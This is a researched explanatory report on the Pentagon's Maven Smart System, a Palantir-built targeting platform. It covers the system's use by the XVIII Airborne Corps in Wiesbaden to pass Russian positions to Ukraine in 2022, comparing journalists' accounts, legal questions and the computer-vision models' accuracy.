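# The Maven Smart System and US Targeting Support to Ukraine from Wiesbaden

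## The software, the Army corps and the Wiesbaden headquarters

The Maven Smart System (MSS) is a map-based software platform that the US military uses to combine intelligence from many sources, pick out possible targets and plan strikes on them. *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026) describes its first real operational use, in support of Ukraine in 2022. After Russia's full-scale invasion that February, US European Command set up a cell to look for Russian forces, with extra staff from the Army's XVIII Airborne Corps. The cell used AI models to search satellite images and passed the locations it found to the Ukrainians, who fired on them. The Americans called these locations "points of interest" to avoid the word "target". The centre of the wider partnership was a US Army garrison in Wiesbaden, Germany, according to *Key takeaways from United States' secret military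 partnership with Ukraine*, a summary of a New York Times investigation reprinted by Deccan Herald.

Much of the detail remains secret. The main public source on the software's role is Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter, through her book *Project Maven* (2026) and her interviews about it. The book draws on hundreds of conversations with people involved. Kraus (2026), in *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, a review of the book, notes that the programme's budget is classified and that reporters have for years been unable to get its records under the Freedom of Information Act. Kraus finds Manson's tone neutral but wonders whether insiders sometimes gave her a curated view. The Times's takeaways, which come from separate reporting, describe the headquarters and what its officers did but do not mention Maven.

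### Programme, models and platform

People use the word "Maven" for at least three things. One is Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that Robert Work, then deputy defense secretary, approved in April 2017. The Marine colonel Drew Cukor ran it until late 2021. Its public aim was only to have AI search drone video for objects, because the military was filming far more than its analysts could watch. Google supplied some of the early algorithms. Its employees protested when they learned of the work in 2018, and the company let the contract run out the following year.

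The programme uses computer-vision models to search images. Engineers train each model on many labelled pictures until it can mark objects of a given kind, such as tanks, in new pictures. Each mark is called a detection, and it may be wrong. The early models worked on drone footage. According to Kraus, the programme began training models for satellite photographs in 2020, partly because satellites are harder than drones to shoot down or jam.

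MSS is the platform on which people view the models' detections. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, treats those detections as one of many feeds into the platform, alongside others such as radar, intercepted signals and documents. So an officer who found a Russian gun "with Maven" may have followed up a detection, or may have read an intercepted radio message on the same map with no computer vision involved.

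Palantir, a data-analysis company, built most of the platform. Cukor had used its software in Afghanistan. He imagined a Google Earth for war, a digital map on which an officer could click a dot and get a coordinate, and had first hoped that Google would make it. Once Google was leaving, he took the idea to Palantir. Manson describes what followed in an interview, *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare* (Hendrix, 2026). Palantir was reluctant at first because it wanted to do the data analysis, not just make a display. Over about six months it developed a pilot in competition with other firms, some of which dropped out. Some people claimed that Cukor favoured Palantir. He disputes this, and Manson understands that the accusation was never upheld.

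Palantir is responsible for only part of the programme. After the Pentagon divided it up in 2022, the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyses satellite and aerial imagery for the US government, took charge of producing the computer-vision models. The Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office (CDAO) paid for the MSS licences. The organisation responsible when a model misses a tank is therefore not the one responsible for a badly designed screen.

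### What an operator sees and does

Before MSS, an analyst might have had to consult several disconnected systems, and sometimes printouts from terminals in different places. CSIS quotes Cukor's estimate that people spent 97 percent of their time gathering data and 3 percent analysing it.

An MSS user works from a single map, which can show the positions of friendly forces and what sensors have detected. The user can switch layers of data on and off. Central Command, which covers the Middle East, had 179 data sources feeding its version in 2024. When a model detects an object in a satellite image or drone video, a yellow box appears around it. The user then has to accept or reject the model's label, and can compare the image with other kinds of sensor data for the same spot without leaving the platform.

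That check can be thorough or very quick. One officer in Manson's book described rapidly agreeing with the algorithm: "Accept. Accept. Accept."

The next steps are clearest from a public demonstration that Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, gave in March 2026, which DefenseScoop's *DOD components face ‘aggressive’ timeline for Maven Smart System transition* (2026) describes. The user moves the object into a workflow with three mouse clicks, and the software keeps it there as a possible target awaiting a decision. The software then proposes ways to strike it, ranking the aircraft or other weapons within reach, which the user can compare by time to strike, distance and fuel. The user picks one, gives the order and watches the result through the same sensor feeds. Stanley said this work had previously taken eight or nine systems, with people moving detections between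 them by hand. A former senior defense official called the video of the demonstration an "extended Palantir commercial".

Members of the team developing MSS told Manson in 2023 and 2024 that their own decision cycle involved a human at six points. With MSS, computers were replacing people at three of those points, and at another the human role was becoming supervisory. A human commander still made the final decision to strike.

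The demonstration is an imperfect guide to the work in Wiesbaden in 2022. It shows an American force choosing among its own weapons, whereas in Wiesbaden US officers gave the Ukrainians a location and Ukrainian crews did the firing. The software in the demonstration had also had four more years of development. DefenseScoop reports that the platform began by identifying objects and later came to track targets and recommend weapons, but it does not date those steps.

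The AI that Donahue's officers used to search for Russian armour in 2022 was computer vision. Language models, the kind of general-purpose text system behind chatbots, came to MSS well after that. Palantir published a demonstration of a battlefield assistant in 2023, but CSIS describes it as an illustration of planned capabilities. Palantir did not announce until November 2024 that it would bring Anthropic's model Claude to classified networks, and CSIS describes Anthropic as the first leading AI company to put its models there. MSS users can now question an assistant in ordinary language, have it analyse documents they upload, and build small tools without writing code. Another newer feature helps officials track requests to share intelligence with foreign partners, and includes a library of disclosure rules that a language model can search. This feature would have been useful in Wiesbaden,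 where the task was to share intelligence with a foreign partner.

### How an airborne corps came to run it

The XVIII Airborne Corps is an Army headquarters at Fort Bragg, North Carolina, with several divisions under it, including the 82nd and 101st Airborne. Its commander in 2020, General Michael Kurilla, led it to adopt MSS and told his staff that he wanted the Army's first "AI-enabled Corps". Brigadier General John Cogbill, the corps's deputy commander, gave this account at a conference, according to Army Times' *This system may allow small Army teams to probe 1,000 targets*.

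Kurilla did this through a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon. In the first, in late 2020, soldiers from the corps worked with Marines. An algorithm searched commercial satellite images and found an inflatable tank standing in the open at Fort Bragg. The system passed the location to a Marine missile unit, which hit the tank, though handing over the target took more than 12 hours. The corps repeated the exercise with changes and had held at least ten rounds by the time Cogbill spoke. The exercises were still running in December 2025, when the Department of War, as the Pentagon now calls itself, described troops at Fort Bragg testing drones and sharing targeting data through MSS.

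Accounts differ on how much credit the corps deserves. Army Times writes that the corps "developed" MSS. According to Kraus, Palantir's prototype already existed when the corps began testing in 2020 whether it could help with targeting. These accounts can both be true if the corps shaped the platform without building it. War Room (2026), a podcast of the US Army War College, introduces Joe O'Callaghan, the corps's former chief of fires (the officer responsible for artillery and other strikes), as one of the system's key architects. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco 2024), a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, credits Project Maven and the corps jointly with putting the software to practical use.

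The corps went to Europe for other reasons. On 2 February 2022, three weeks before the invasion, the Pentagon announced that it was moving part of the corps to Germany as a headquarters able to run a joint task force. The move was one of several meant to reassure NATO allies while Russian troops massed on Ukraine's borders. So when the war began, the Army staff with the most practice using MSS for targeting already had people in Germany. Kurilla left that spring to lead Central Command, where he introduced parts of the Maven system. General Christopher Donahue took over the corps and, according to Kraus, expanded Maven's early support to Ukraine.

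### Who was where

US European Command, which has authority over US forces across the region, has its headquarters in Stuttgart. US Army Europe and Africa, the Army headquarters under it, is at Clay Kaserne, a barracks in Wiesbaden. Donahue and his corps staff worked there, and in the spring of 2022 a group of Ukrainian officers under Lieutenant General Mykhaylo Zabrodskyi joined them.

The American-led Task Force Dragon brought them together. According to the Times's takeaways, US and Ukrainian officers met each morning to set priorities, and intelligence officers from the US and other coalition countries searched for targets. The Biden administration also let the task force send about a dozen military advisers from Wiesbaden to Kyiv, and later raised the number to about three dozen.

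Manson's targeting cell and the Times's task force were probably not the same body, though they overlapped in time, purpose and the corps staff who took part. Manson describes European Command setting up a cell in the first days of the war, before Zabrodskyi's officers had arrived, while the Times describes a standing partnership that included Ukrainians. Most likely, the cell came first and its work continued inside the larger partnership.

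Donahue's staff were in Wiesbaden temporarily. In November 2022 the Pentagon announced a permanent headquarters there for military aid to Ukraine, the Security Assistance Group-Ukraine, which took over from them. US and Ukrainian officers continued to work together in Wiesbaden, and in January 2024 they planned a campaign against about 100 Russian military targets in Crimea. Most of the reporting on MSS concerns the corps's work, which took place mainly in 2022.

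### The system since then

MSS spread quickly after its use in supporting Ukraine. In May 2024, two years after that work began, the Pentagon signed a five-year contract with Palantir worth up to $480 million. The contract initially covered five major commands, including European Command. A year later the Pentagon raised the ceiling to nearly $1.3 billion. NATO bought its own version in the spring of 2025, and heise online's *Palantir* reports that the alliance uses it to monitor the battlefield, manage logistics and find targets. By March 2026 every US combatant command had the system, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026).

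That month Steve Feinberg, the deputy defense secretary, ordered the Pentagon to make MSS a programme of record by the end of September. A programme of record has its own place in the defense budget, so it no longer depends on money found from year to year. Feinberg's memo also moved oversight of MSS from the NGA to the CDAO, and moved its contracts to an existing Army agreement. Project Maven, as distinct from the MSS platform, had already become a programme of record at the NGA in 2023, according to a Palantir press release quoted in DefenseScoop (2026).

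It is unclear whether the Pentagon met his deadline. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) still described the change as an instruction on 22 September, eight days before it was due. James Mazol, a Pentagon official, said that day that Maven had passed 100,000 users, up from about 50,000 in January, and linked the growth to the war with Iran that began in February. The reported figure in May 2025 was just over 20,000.

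Many of the new users do work other than targeting. Edwards (2026), in *Cameron Stanley*, reports that MSS now also supports logistics, readiness and budgeting, and Croxton (2026), in *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app*, cites Stanley's estimate that it has replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems. *The Brain of the Battlefield*, published by DVIDS, the US military's media service, describes how the Army's V Corps used MSS in Europe in an exercise tied to the defence of NATO's eastern flank.

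The language models the software uses are changing too. Anthropic refused to drop its limits on using Claude for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon responded by labelling the company a supply-chain risk. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, reported that by September the department expected to have all its classified AI work on other companies' models within weeks.

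According to Vincent's *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access* (2026), the Marine Corps opened MSS accounts to authorised staff at every level of its covered units on 1 October. Harper's *Coast Guard’s updated Force Design plan includes Maven Smart System* (2026) reports that the Coast Guard added the system to its modernisation plan in November.

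## How targeting information reached Ukraine, according to those who took part

US officials rarely talk about how they passed Russian positions to Ukraine. Most of what the public knows comes from three journalists who interviewed people involved: Katrina Manson of Bloomberg, and David Sanger and Adam Entous of the New York Times.

### Three sets of interviews

Manson has the closest view of the software. In about 2023 the XVIII Airborne Corps gave her an unclassified demonstration of MSS, and Bloomberg published her article on it in February 2024. She told Hendrix that for her book she spoke to Drew Cukor, Project Maven's former chief, every Friday for a year. She did more than 200 interviews in total, according to Topping Books' description of *Project Maven*. But Cukor had left the project before the invasion, so for Ukraine she depended on other people. According to Kraus, Donahue was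 one of them. *Command & Deploy*, David's review of the book, quotes a Ukrainian army officer she spoke to.

Sanger covers Maven in one part of *New Cold Wars* (2024), a book on US rivalry with Russia and China. The Australian Financial Review published an extract under the title *Eric Schmidt is helping build Ukraine’s war machine*. Sanger names some of his sources, including Donahue, who called the war "our laboratory", and Jack Shanahan, the general who oversaw Project Maven at its start. Sanger does not name the two men in his most detailed scene, a meeting on the Polish border.

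Entous's March 2025 article is based on more than 300 interviews. Evans writes in *America’s involvement in Ukraine is finally being revealed* that it came out of a year-long investigation. Entous says the most about how the partnership ran from day to day. He quotes both Ukrainians and Americans, including General Zabrodskyi, who said his mission in Wiesbaden was to find out who Donahue was and how much he could do for Ukraine.

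Evans, like the Times's takeaways, retells Entous's findings without mentioning Maven. *Out of the Shadows* (Jones 2026), a study for the US Army War College, relies heavily on Entous to describe Wiesbaden and does not mention Maven in its account of the war. The evidence for Maven's role therefore comes mainly from Manson and Sanger, and the evidence for the procedures in Wiesbaden mainly from Entous. The two sets of evidence overlap on the corps, whose staff used Maven for Ukraine in 2022, according to Manson, and worked in Wiesbaden in the same months, according to Entous. Donahue features in the accounts by Manson, Sanger and Entous, so some of the agreement between them may come from him.

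### The meeting on the Polish border

Sanger describes one of the earliest reported uses of Maven in the war. One morning after the invasion, while Russian troops were still trying to reach Kyiv, a senior US military official met one of Ukraine's top generals at the border. The official had a tablet in his car running Maven through Palantir's software, connected to a Starlink satellite terminal. It showed many of the feeds that US operators could see at their base, including the movements of Russian armour and the chatter among Russian forces.

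The Ukrainian general was certain his troops had retaken a city. The American had intelligence that suggested otherwise and proposed calling one of the general's field commanders. The American turned out to be right. According to Sanger, the Ukrainian was both impressed and angry, and said that US forces should be fighting beside his own. The American replied that President Biden had forbidden it, but he could offer an evolving picture of the battlefield.

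If the scene is accurate, the Americans were using the software for Ukraine within weeks of the invasion, which fits Manson's account of a targeting cell set up in February 2022. By May they were supplying a list of locations, which was narrower than a picture but more useful to a gun crew.

### From a sighting to a strike

Take an imaginary case, a Russian rocket launcher parked beside a wood in eastern Ukraine in July 2022.

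Work on a target would start before anyone had seen it. A team of about 20 Ukrainian intelligence officers, planners and communications staff had joined the Americans in Wiesbaden. At the morning meetings, Evans writes, the two sides reviewed Russia's ground forces and weapons and picked out the "ripest, highest-value targets". If rocket launchers in a particular area ranked high, the intelligence officers would look for them. This step comes from Entous's reporting, and nobody has described MSS playing a part in it.

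The search drew on satellite images, radio emissions and intercepted messages. Jones, citing press coverage at the time, reports that some of the signals came from US and allied aircraft flying over Poland and Romania, and some from the intelligence services of the Baltic states, which had agreed with the Americans to concentrate on different parts of Ukraine. In Manson's account, MSS contributed at this step through the detections that computer-vision models made in the satellite images. The tablet Sanger describes, which included intercepted chatter, suggests that officers could see other kinds of intelligence in the same place. So the launcher might first appear as a detection, or a radio signal might lead an analyst to check the images for it.

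Maven also took in social media data, though how the data was used is less clear. Manson told Hendrix that the Americans used posts from Ukraine to judge whether local people were losing the will to fight Russia, which helped them decide where to direct support. She distinguished this from picking out targets. The Kyiv Independent, reporting on the Times's 2024 article about Maven, lists Russian soldiers' Instagram feeds among the system's data, and those could have helped locate troops.

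Next, a person would check the find. Kraus, drawing on Manson's book, writes that Maven kept a human in the loop in its work for Ukraine. The Americans also had to remove anything that would reveal how they knew where the launcher was. According to Kraus, the corps sometimes shared 70 targets in a day with Maven's help, and its record was 267. Spread evenly over 24 hours, 267 targets is one about every five and a half minutes, so either the checks were quick or several people were doing them at once.

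Task Force Dragon then sent the location to the Ukrainians over a secure communications system. Jones, following Entous, writes that they received only the coordinates and a priority level. Manson reports that the package often also included the elevation and the time of the sighting. The time matters for a target such as a launcher, which may have moved since it was seen. The task force first tried the procedure on a single stationary target and soon used it for several targets in one battle.

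A Ukrainian officer who received the coordinates could find out whether a launcher was there, but because the source was hidden, he could not tell from them whether an algorithm, an analyst or an intercepted call had found it. Ukrainian praise for the intelligence is therefore weak evidence about Maven in particular, unless the officer had some other way of knowing the source.

The Ukrainians made the final decision to fire, but how freely they made it depended on the weapon. For HIMARS, the truck-mounted launchers of satellite-guided rockets that the US supplied from mid-2022, the task force reviewed Ukraine's target lists and advised on where to put the launchers and when to strike. The Times's takeaways state that the task force "vetted and oversaw virtually every HIMARS strike" in the war's first year. American support could also continue after a strike. When a Russian army headquarters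 in the Kherson area moved after one attack, the Americans tracked it to its new location and the Ukrainians hit it again, according to Evans.

Estimates of how fast this worked vary widely. Manson told Bateman that the Ukrainians sometimes acted against a target only seconds after the Americans found it. Jones, citing press reports from the spring of 2022, says it took 30 minutes to an hour just for intelligence to reach Ukraine through a secure portal. The process later got faster, but seconds can only describe the best cases, perhaps when a weapon was already waiting, and Manson was speaking off the cuff.

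### Where the accounts conflict

The most important disagreement is over what the Americans sent the Ukrainians. Sanger writes that they gave general guidance but held back "precise targeting data". Entous reports that they passed on coordinates, and the Times's summary of his work calls the information precise.

Manson's book offers a way to reconcile these accounts. Kraus's review describes the location data in the packages as "slightly imprecise". If so, the Ukrainians did get coordinates, but might have had to locate the launcher more precisely themselves before firing, for instance with a drone. That fits Sanger's remark that drone footage soon became a crucial source of precise targeting data for Ukraine. The imprecision would also have let American officials say truthfully that they were not supplying a finished target.

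Sanger's statement is hard to accept as a description of all US support. A satellite-guided rocket flies to the coordinates its crew enters, so somebody had to supply an exact location for each HIMARS strike, and the task force was overseeing those strikes. Entous reports that for later attacks on Crimea, American and British officers oversaw nearly everything, from determining the coordinates to calculating the missiles' flight paths. Sanger's statement may describe the rule for ordinary points of interest, or what officials were willing to tell him in 2024.

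The accounts also differ on what the Ukrainians could see. Sanger writes that they received a version of the technology that did not depend on the most sensitive American intelligence or advanced systems. Entous says the task force sent them coordinates and priorities. Both could be true if the Ukrainians had a reduced map display as well as a separate list of points, but it is unclear who in Ukraine used the reduced version, or when. It does not seem to have reached the front. Field commanders told Sanger that the early hope of sending the picture to soldiers' phones and tablets had never come true.

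The Ukrainians also built what Sanger calls a shadow Project Maven. They used commercial satellite images from Maxar and Planet Labs, posts from Twitter and Telegram, and the locations of Russian soldiers who had left their phones on. A Ukrainian officer who talks about AI-assisted targeting may therefore mean Ukraine's own system rather than the American one.

Sanger writes that the technology used in an intelligence centre he calls "the pit" had evolved from Project Maven. He places the pit inside an American base in Europe, more than 1,600 kilometres west of Ukraine, but does not name the base. It was very probably in Wiesbaden, which is roughly that far from Kyiv, though much nearer to Ukraine's border. The pit's work also matches Entous's description of Wiesbaden, where American and allied officers combined intelligence to find Russian forces. Sanger's account is therefore the most direct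 link between the software and the Wiesbaden centre.

### "Points of interest" and the limits on sharing

Officials worried that calling the locations "targets" would provoke Russia. Manson told Bateman that the Americans also wanted wording just short of the legal definition of a target to avoid getting into trouble, but got into trouble anyway. They called aircraft and other airborne threats "tracks of interest". Jones sees this vocabulary as a form of plausible deniability.

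The term has since been used beyond its original purpose. A US Central Command spokesperson told Manson in 2026 that AI tools were helping to generate "points of interest" in the war with Iran, where American forces were doing the shooting themselves.

In the first weeks of the war, lawyers in the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies restricted the targeting information that the US could give Ukraine. Some members of Congress complained that the intelligence was too slow and lacked detail, while others feared that it was drawing the US into the war. The administration relaxed its guidelines in early March but still withheld data that would help Ukraine retake Crimea and the parts of the eastern Donbas region that Russia had controlled before the invasion.

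In April, as Russia moved its forces east, Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin and Avril Haines, the director of national intelligence, lifted that restriction. Two important prohibitions remained, according to Jones. The US would not help Ukraine hit targets inside Russia, and it would not reveal the whereabouts of the most senior Russian leaders, such as the chief of the armed forces. The US did reportedly give Ukraine the locations of mobile command posts, and Ukrainian strikes on these posts killed generals.

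The sinking of the *Moskva* that month showed how little control the Americans had over how Ukraine used the information they shared. On a routine call, US naval officers identified a ship in the Black Sea as the *Moskva*, the flagship of Russia's Black Sea Fleet. The Ukrainians acknowledged this and soon afterwards sank it with missiles, without telling the Americans of their plan. US officials were angry and alarmed, but they kept sharing information about Russian ships.

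The administration continued to loosen the limits. In October 2022, according to Jones, it let the Navy share the positions of Russian ships outside Crimean waters. In the spring of 2024, when Russia threatened the city of Kharkiv, the administration let officers in Wiesbaden give precise coordinates within a zone on the Russian side of the border, known as the "ops box". It enlarged the box after North Korean troops joined the fighting. By then the CIA could also ask for exceptions, called variances, to the policy that barred it from supporting strikes on Russian soil. Under one variance, it helped Ukraine plan a drone attack that September on a munitions depot at Toropets, 290 miles north of the border.

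These later changes concern US intelligence support as a whole. The corps had gone home by the end of October 2022, and none of the accounts of the ops box or the Toropets attack mentions Maven.

### Part of Ukraine's kill chain

A kill chain is the sequence of finding a target, deciding whether to strike it, striking it, and checking the result. Jones argues that American intelligence and the US military became part of Ukraine's kill chain. A European intelligence chief had already told Entous that NATO officials in Wiesbaden "are part of the kill chain now."

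Jones thinks this intelligence support raised the risk of war between the US and Russia, partly because it tested international law and partly because the US could not always control what Ukraine did with the intelligence. He writes that Washington "abetted horizontal and vertical escalation", meaning that it helped the war spread to new places and involve more powerful weapons. He still considers the sharing vital to Ukraine's defence, and judges that the administration's habit of moving in small steps kept the risk down. Since he works from published sources and takes much of his Wiesbaden material from Entous, his study interprets the reporting but does not independently confirm it. He criticises American intelligence support in general, and discusses AI only as a broad investment by the intelligence agencies.

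The official position is that the US shared intelligence but took no part in Ukraine's targeting decisions. The Pentagon's spokesman said this in 2022, after the sinking of the *Moskva* and a Times report that American intelligence was helping to kill Russian generals. The *Moskva* case supports his statement, because the Ukrainians acted without telling anyone. So does their habit, until the summer of 2022, of keeping their operational plans from the Americans. His statement is harder to reconcile with the morning meetings, where American officers helped decide which Russian forces to look for, and harder still with the oversight of HIMARS strikes, which began soon afterwards.

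The law does not settle the matter. One of the two legal questions is whether the help was lawful. Article 51 of the UN Charter allows a state under armed attack to defend itself and ask others to help, even with force. Some lawyers argue that giving Ukraine intelligence for specific attacks was itself a use of force, but was lawful under Article 51.

The help also raised the question of whether the US had become a cobelligerent, a party to the war alongside Ukraine. A party to a war can be acting lawfully, but its forces are legitimate military targets for the other side. Michael Schmitt, a legal scholar whom Jones cites, concluded that the US could tell Ukraine about Russia's intentions, its plan of attack and the disposition of its forces without becoming a party. Intelligence for particular strikes is a harder case. Scholars and government lawyers drew the line between supplying intelligence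 and either taking part in targeting decisions or giving direct targeting support. A former Pentagon lawyer called it "a very fine line" and warned that directly enabling specific operations might make a state a party.

That test depends on what the Americans did, not on the name "point of interest." Giving the Ukrainians a location they were free to ignore is close to ordinary intelligence sharing. Calculating a missile's flight path to Crimea looks much more like direct targeting support. HIMARS strikes fall somewhere in between, and where exactly depends on whether the task force's vetting amounted to advice or a veto.

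In practice, Washington worried more about Russia's reaction than about the legal argument, but that worry also faded. US officials at NATO headquarters told researchers whom Jones cites that they became less afraid of escalation as Russia made clear that it saw no difference between military support organised by the alliance and support from individual members.

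## How well the detection software worked

When European Command's cell began searching satellite images for Russian forces in February 2022, the computer-vision models often failed to recognise a tank. Manson told The Wire China that the models could not pick out objects in snow, or tell an intact tank from one that had lost its turret. Nearly all the published figures on the models' performance in Ukraine come from her reporting, so reviews and interviews that agree are usually repeating the same source.

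Other figures come from tests and exercises by the XVIII Airborne Corps in the United States. They are limited evidence of how well the software worked in Ukraine, because the soldiers were looking for practice targets and could fire on them themselves.

### Retraining for Ukraine

A computer-vision model learns what usually surrounds an object as well as what the object looks like. Most of Project Maven's early pictures came from drones over the Middle East and other places where the US was fighting insurgents. Even there, the models performed poorly at first. In Somalia in 2017 they labelled clouds as flying school buses, and Kraus writes that more than half of their detections were wrong. The models later improved, and *Project Maven* reports success rates of 70 percent in Afghanistan. But the rate dropped to 30 percent in the Philippines, where people walked in front of green jungle instead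 of dusty yellow ground.

*Point, click, destroy* (2026), a review of the book in The Economist, makes the comparison. The review circulates online as an unsigned repost, but the book's publisher quotes the same phrases and credits them to the magazine.

In Ukraine the models' detection scores fell to between 10 and 30 percent. Snow changed the background, and the Russian vehicles were new to models trained on other wars. Wrecks caused a separate problem, because a model that cannot distinguish a destroyed tank from a working one cannot help check whether a strike succeeded and may lead people back to the wreck.

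The Americans responded by gathering more satellite images, including many of the long column of Russian tanks heading for Kyiv, and sending them to the companies that made the models. According to Bateman and Manson, the companies retrained the models overnight, while the Americans called Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business, AWS, to demand better models. The images of the column were probably good training material because they showed many Russian vehicles in a known place in winter, but they would have helped less with detecting a single tank under trees.

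"Overnight" describes only one round of retraining. Manson told The Wire China that the scores started to rise again but that this "took time", and she did not say how high they got. Kraus writes that the corps was frequently passing locations to Ukraine by May, after resolving some early technical difficulties. Bloomberg's *Inside Project Maven, the US Military's Mysterious AI Project* (2024), a podcast episode with Manson, reports more than 50 rounds of improvement to MSS in the first ten months of support to Ukraine. That is about one every six days, compared with the 90-day development cycle Probasco describes for the corps's exercises. The 50 rounds covered the whole platform, so some may have changed the map or the workflow rather than the models.

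In 2021 and 2022, according to The Economist's review, the Americans cut more than 1,500 algorithms down to about two dozen for use in Ukraine. The review does not give their criteria. Some of the rejected algorithms may have been poor and others irrelevant, such as those for finding objects that the Russian army did not have. Replacing an algorithm was slow because training one could take 10,000 accurately labeled images.

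### What the work for Ukraine produced and cost

According to the review, Maven found more than 260 potential targets for Ukraine on one day in 2022. This is almost certainly the record day of 267 that Kraus mentions, but Kraus writes that the corps passed the targets on with Maven's help. If Kraus is right, 267 is the number left after people had checked the possible targets, and some may have started with an intercepted signal rather than a detection by the software. Neither source says how many detections people rejected that day, how many of the 267 were really Russian forces, or how many the Ukrainians hit.

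Cloud computing for this work cost about $1 million a month. The corps shared 70 locations only on some days, but even if it had done so every day, the computing would have cost about $480 per location. The true cost was much higher, because the $1 million leaves out the satellites, the staff and the people who label training images. Manson told The Wire China that the NGA, which produces the models, now has a $700 million contract out for labelling alone.

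Manson concluded in her interview with Hendrix that Maven "still wasn't good enough" in Ukraine, but that the US military could argue internally that MSS was "really, really helpful". The two statements are consistent if much of the help came from the platform and its other feeds rather than from the models.

### False detections

A model can miss a tank or mark something else as one. The second error, a false detection, matters a great deal when the search covers a large area. According to The Economist's review, Maven was still making ten false detections per square kilometre well after its first use in Ukraine.

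At that rate, the model would produce 1,000 false detections in 100 square kilometres of farmland, which people would have to reject. They might be barns, tractors or piles of earth. If the area also contained 50 Russian tanks and the model found 60 percent of them, analysts would receive 1,030 detections, of which 30, or about one in 34, would be real. The model would miss the other 20 tanks.

If an analyst spent five seconds on each detection, checking the square would take one person about 86 minutes, or 20 people a little over four minutes. This is still much faster than searching the whole image by eye. But an analyst who has just rejected 30 barns in a row may well reject a tank that comes next, and one who is rushing to accept detections may mistake a barn for a target.

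Engineers can reduce false detections by raising the model's confidence threshold, but the model will then miss more real objects. Analysts can also reduce false detections by searching less ground. Ukraine covers about 600,000 square kilometres, so a single pass over the whole country would produce six million false detections at the reported rate. Searching only along a particular road, or where someone has picked up Russian radio signals, would remove most of them.

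The review does not make clear which model, place and date the figure of ten describes, or whether the model was detecting one kind of object or many. It mentions Ukraine only to show how much time had passed, so the figure may come from another region. The rate would differ between snow, city streets and open desert. The example shows only what a rate of ten would mean for the people doing the checking.

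### Models against human analysts

The best-known accuracy figures come from Bloomberg, which reported that soldiers in the XVIII Airborne Corps correctly identify a tank about 84 percent of the time, compared with closer to 60 percent for Maven. Experts told Manson that Maven's accuracy could fall as low as 30 percent when the image contained snow or cloud, or when the model was used to find a new type of object.

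Little is public about how the corps made this comparison. Bloomberg does not say how many images the corps used, where they came from or how long the soldiers had to look at them. It is also unclear whether the scores count false detections. The 60 percent could be the share of tanks the model found, in which case the model could also have marked a thousand barns, as in the farmland example. It could instead be the share of the model's marks that were correct, which would not show how many tanks the model missed.

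Manson told The Wire China that the Project Maven team had already struggled to test its models' accuracy, partly because it had no baseline for human performance. The corps's 84 percent is a baseline for its own soldiers identifying tanks, but it doesn't show how well tired analysts would do on cloudy pictures of eastern Ukraine. The team also argued that comparing the algorithms with people was unfair to the algorithms, which could search far more territory than any person and leave people to check what they found.

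In 2022 the chief technology officer of Maxar, a satellite company, told CSIS that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of the company's images. This is a strong argument for using a model that finds 60 percent of the tanks, even if a person would do better on any one image, because nobody would otherwise look at most of them.

Models can also detect things faster than people. The Economist's review describes an analyst who took 40 seconds to spot a shepherd walking into view just before an American drone strike. When the Maven team later ran the same video through the software, it detected him in less than a second. This is a single case, though, and it does not show how often the software would miss someone whom an analyst saw.

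The corps's soldiers trusted the models more in some conditions than in others. They told Probasco's researchers that an algorithm once performed worse after the weather shifted, and they worked with the developers to improve it. Operators also switched algorithms off when accuracy dropped, a sensible safeguard that depends on someone noticing the drop.

### Speed and staffing in exercises

The most impressive claims about MSS came from the corps's Scarlet Dragon exercises, which measured speed and staff numbers more than accuracy. Each exercise began with simple simulations and worked up to units firing live ammunition at practice targets, with software developers present to fix problems.

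In the first exercise, in late 2020, it took 743 minutes to pass a target digitally to the unit that would fire on it. By August 2024 it took less than one minute, according to Brigadier General Cogbill, whose account Army Times reported. These figures measure the speed of the handover, not how well the software detected targets. The inflatable tank in the first exercise was also very easy to find. In Ukraine, handing over a location also meant removing signs of its source and sending it to another country's army, and the exercise figures do not include the time for those steps.

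In Manson's February 2024 article for Bloomberg, an experienced officer estimated that he could sign off on as many as 80 targets an hour with Maven, compared with 30 without it. That would cut the time for each decision from two minutes to 45 seconds. His figures did not come from a timed trial, and they don't show whether he made more mistakes at the higher speed.

Probasco reports the most widely repeated result, which is that about 20 people using MSS matched the performance of the more than 2,000 staff in the US cell that handled urgent targets during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Many people regard that cell as the most efficient in US military history.

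Her study draws on her team's interviews from June 2023 to February 2024 and a visit to one development exercise in June 2023. She set out to explain how the military built MSS, not to test it, and she does not say whether "performance" in the comparison meant the number of targets, the time spent on each, or something else. The cell in Iraq was also working in a real war, with an enemy trying to hide and shoot back.

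The comparison of 20 people with 2,000 overstates how much the software reduced labour, because it leaves out people who worked outside the targeting cell. Palantir engineers worked beside the corps in exercises and on deployments. Will Roper, who proposed what became Project Maven, told Bloomberg that thousands of people had labelled data to train its algorithms. Some of the labour had therefore moved from the targeting cell to the companies and the labellers. The software still reduced the total labour needed, because their work could serve many cells at once.

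CSIS dates the result to exercises in 2023 and 2024, after the corps had left Wiesbaden. The corps may have applied what it learned in Ukraine to these exercises, but the exercises can't show how many people the work for Ukraine needed in 2022. Probasco's other well-known number, 1,000 decisions an hour, is a goal that Army leaders set for the future. To meet it, each member of a 20-person team would have to make 50 decisions an hour, or one every 72 seconds. Decisions to dismiss a target also count.

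### Performance since 2024

Officials have since reported large gains in speed. Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, then director of the NGA, said in May 2025 that one targeting cell had cut the time between sensing a target and engaging it from hours to minutes, though Breaking Defense (2025) notes that this was in an exercise. An NGA account in The Cipher Brief says that latency, the delay before a model produces its detections, improved by 80 percent in one year. Images would then take a fifth as long to process, but the detections might be no more accurate than before.

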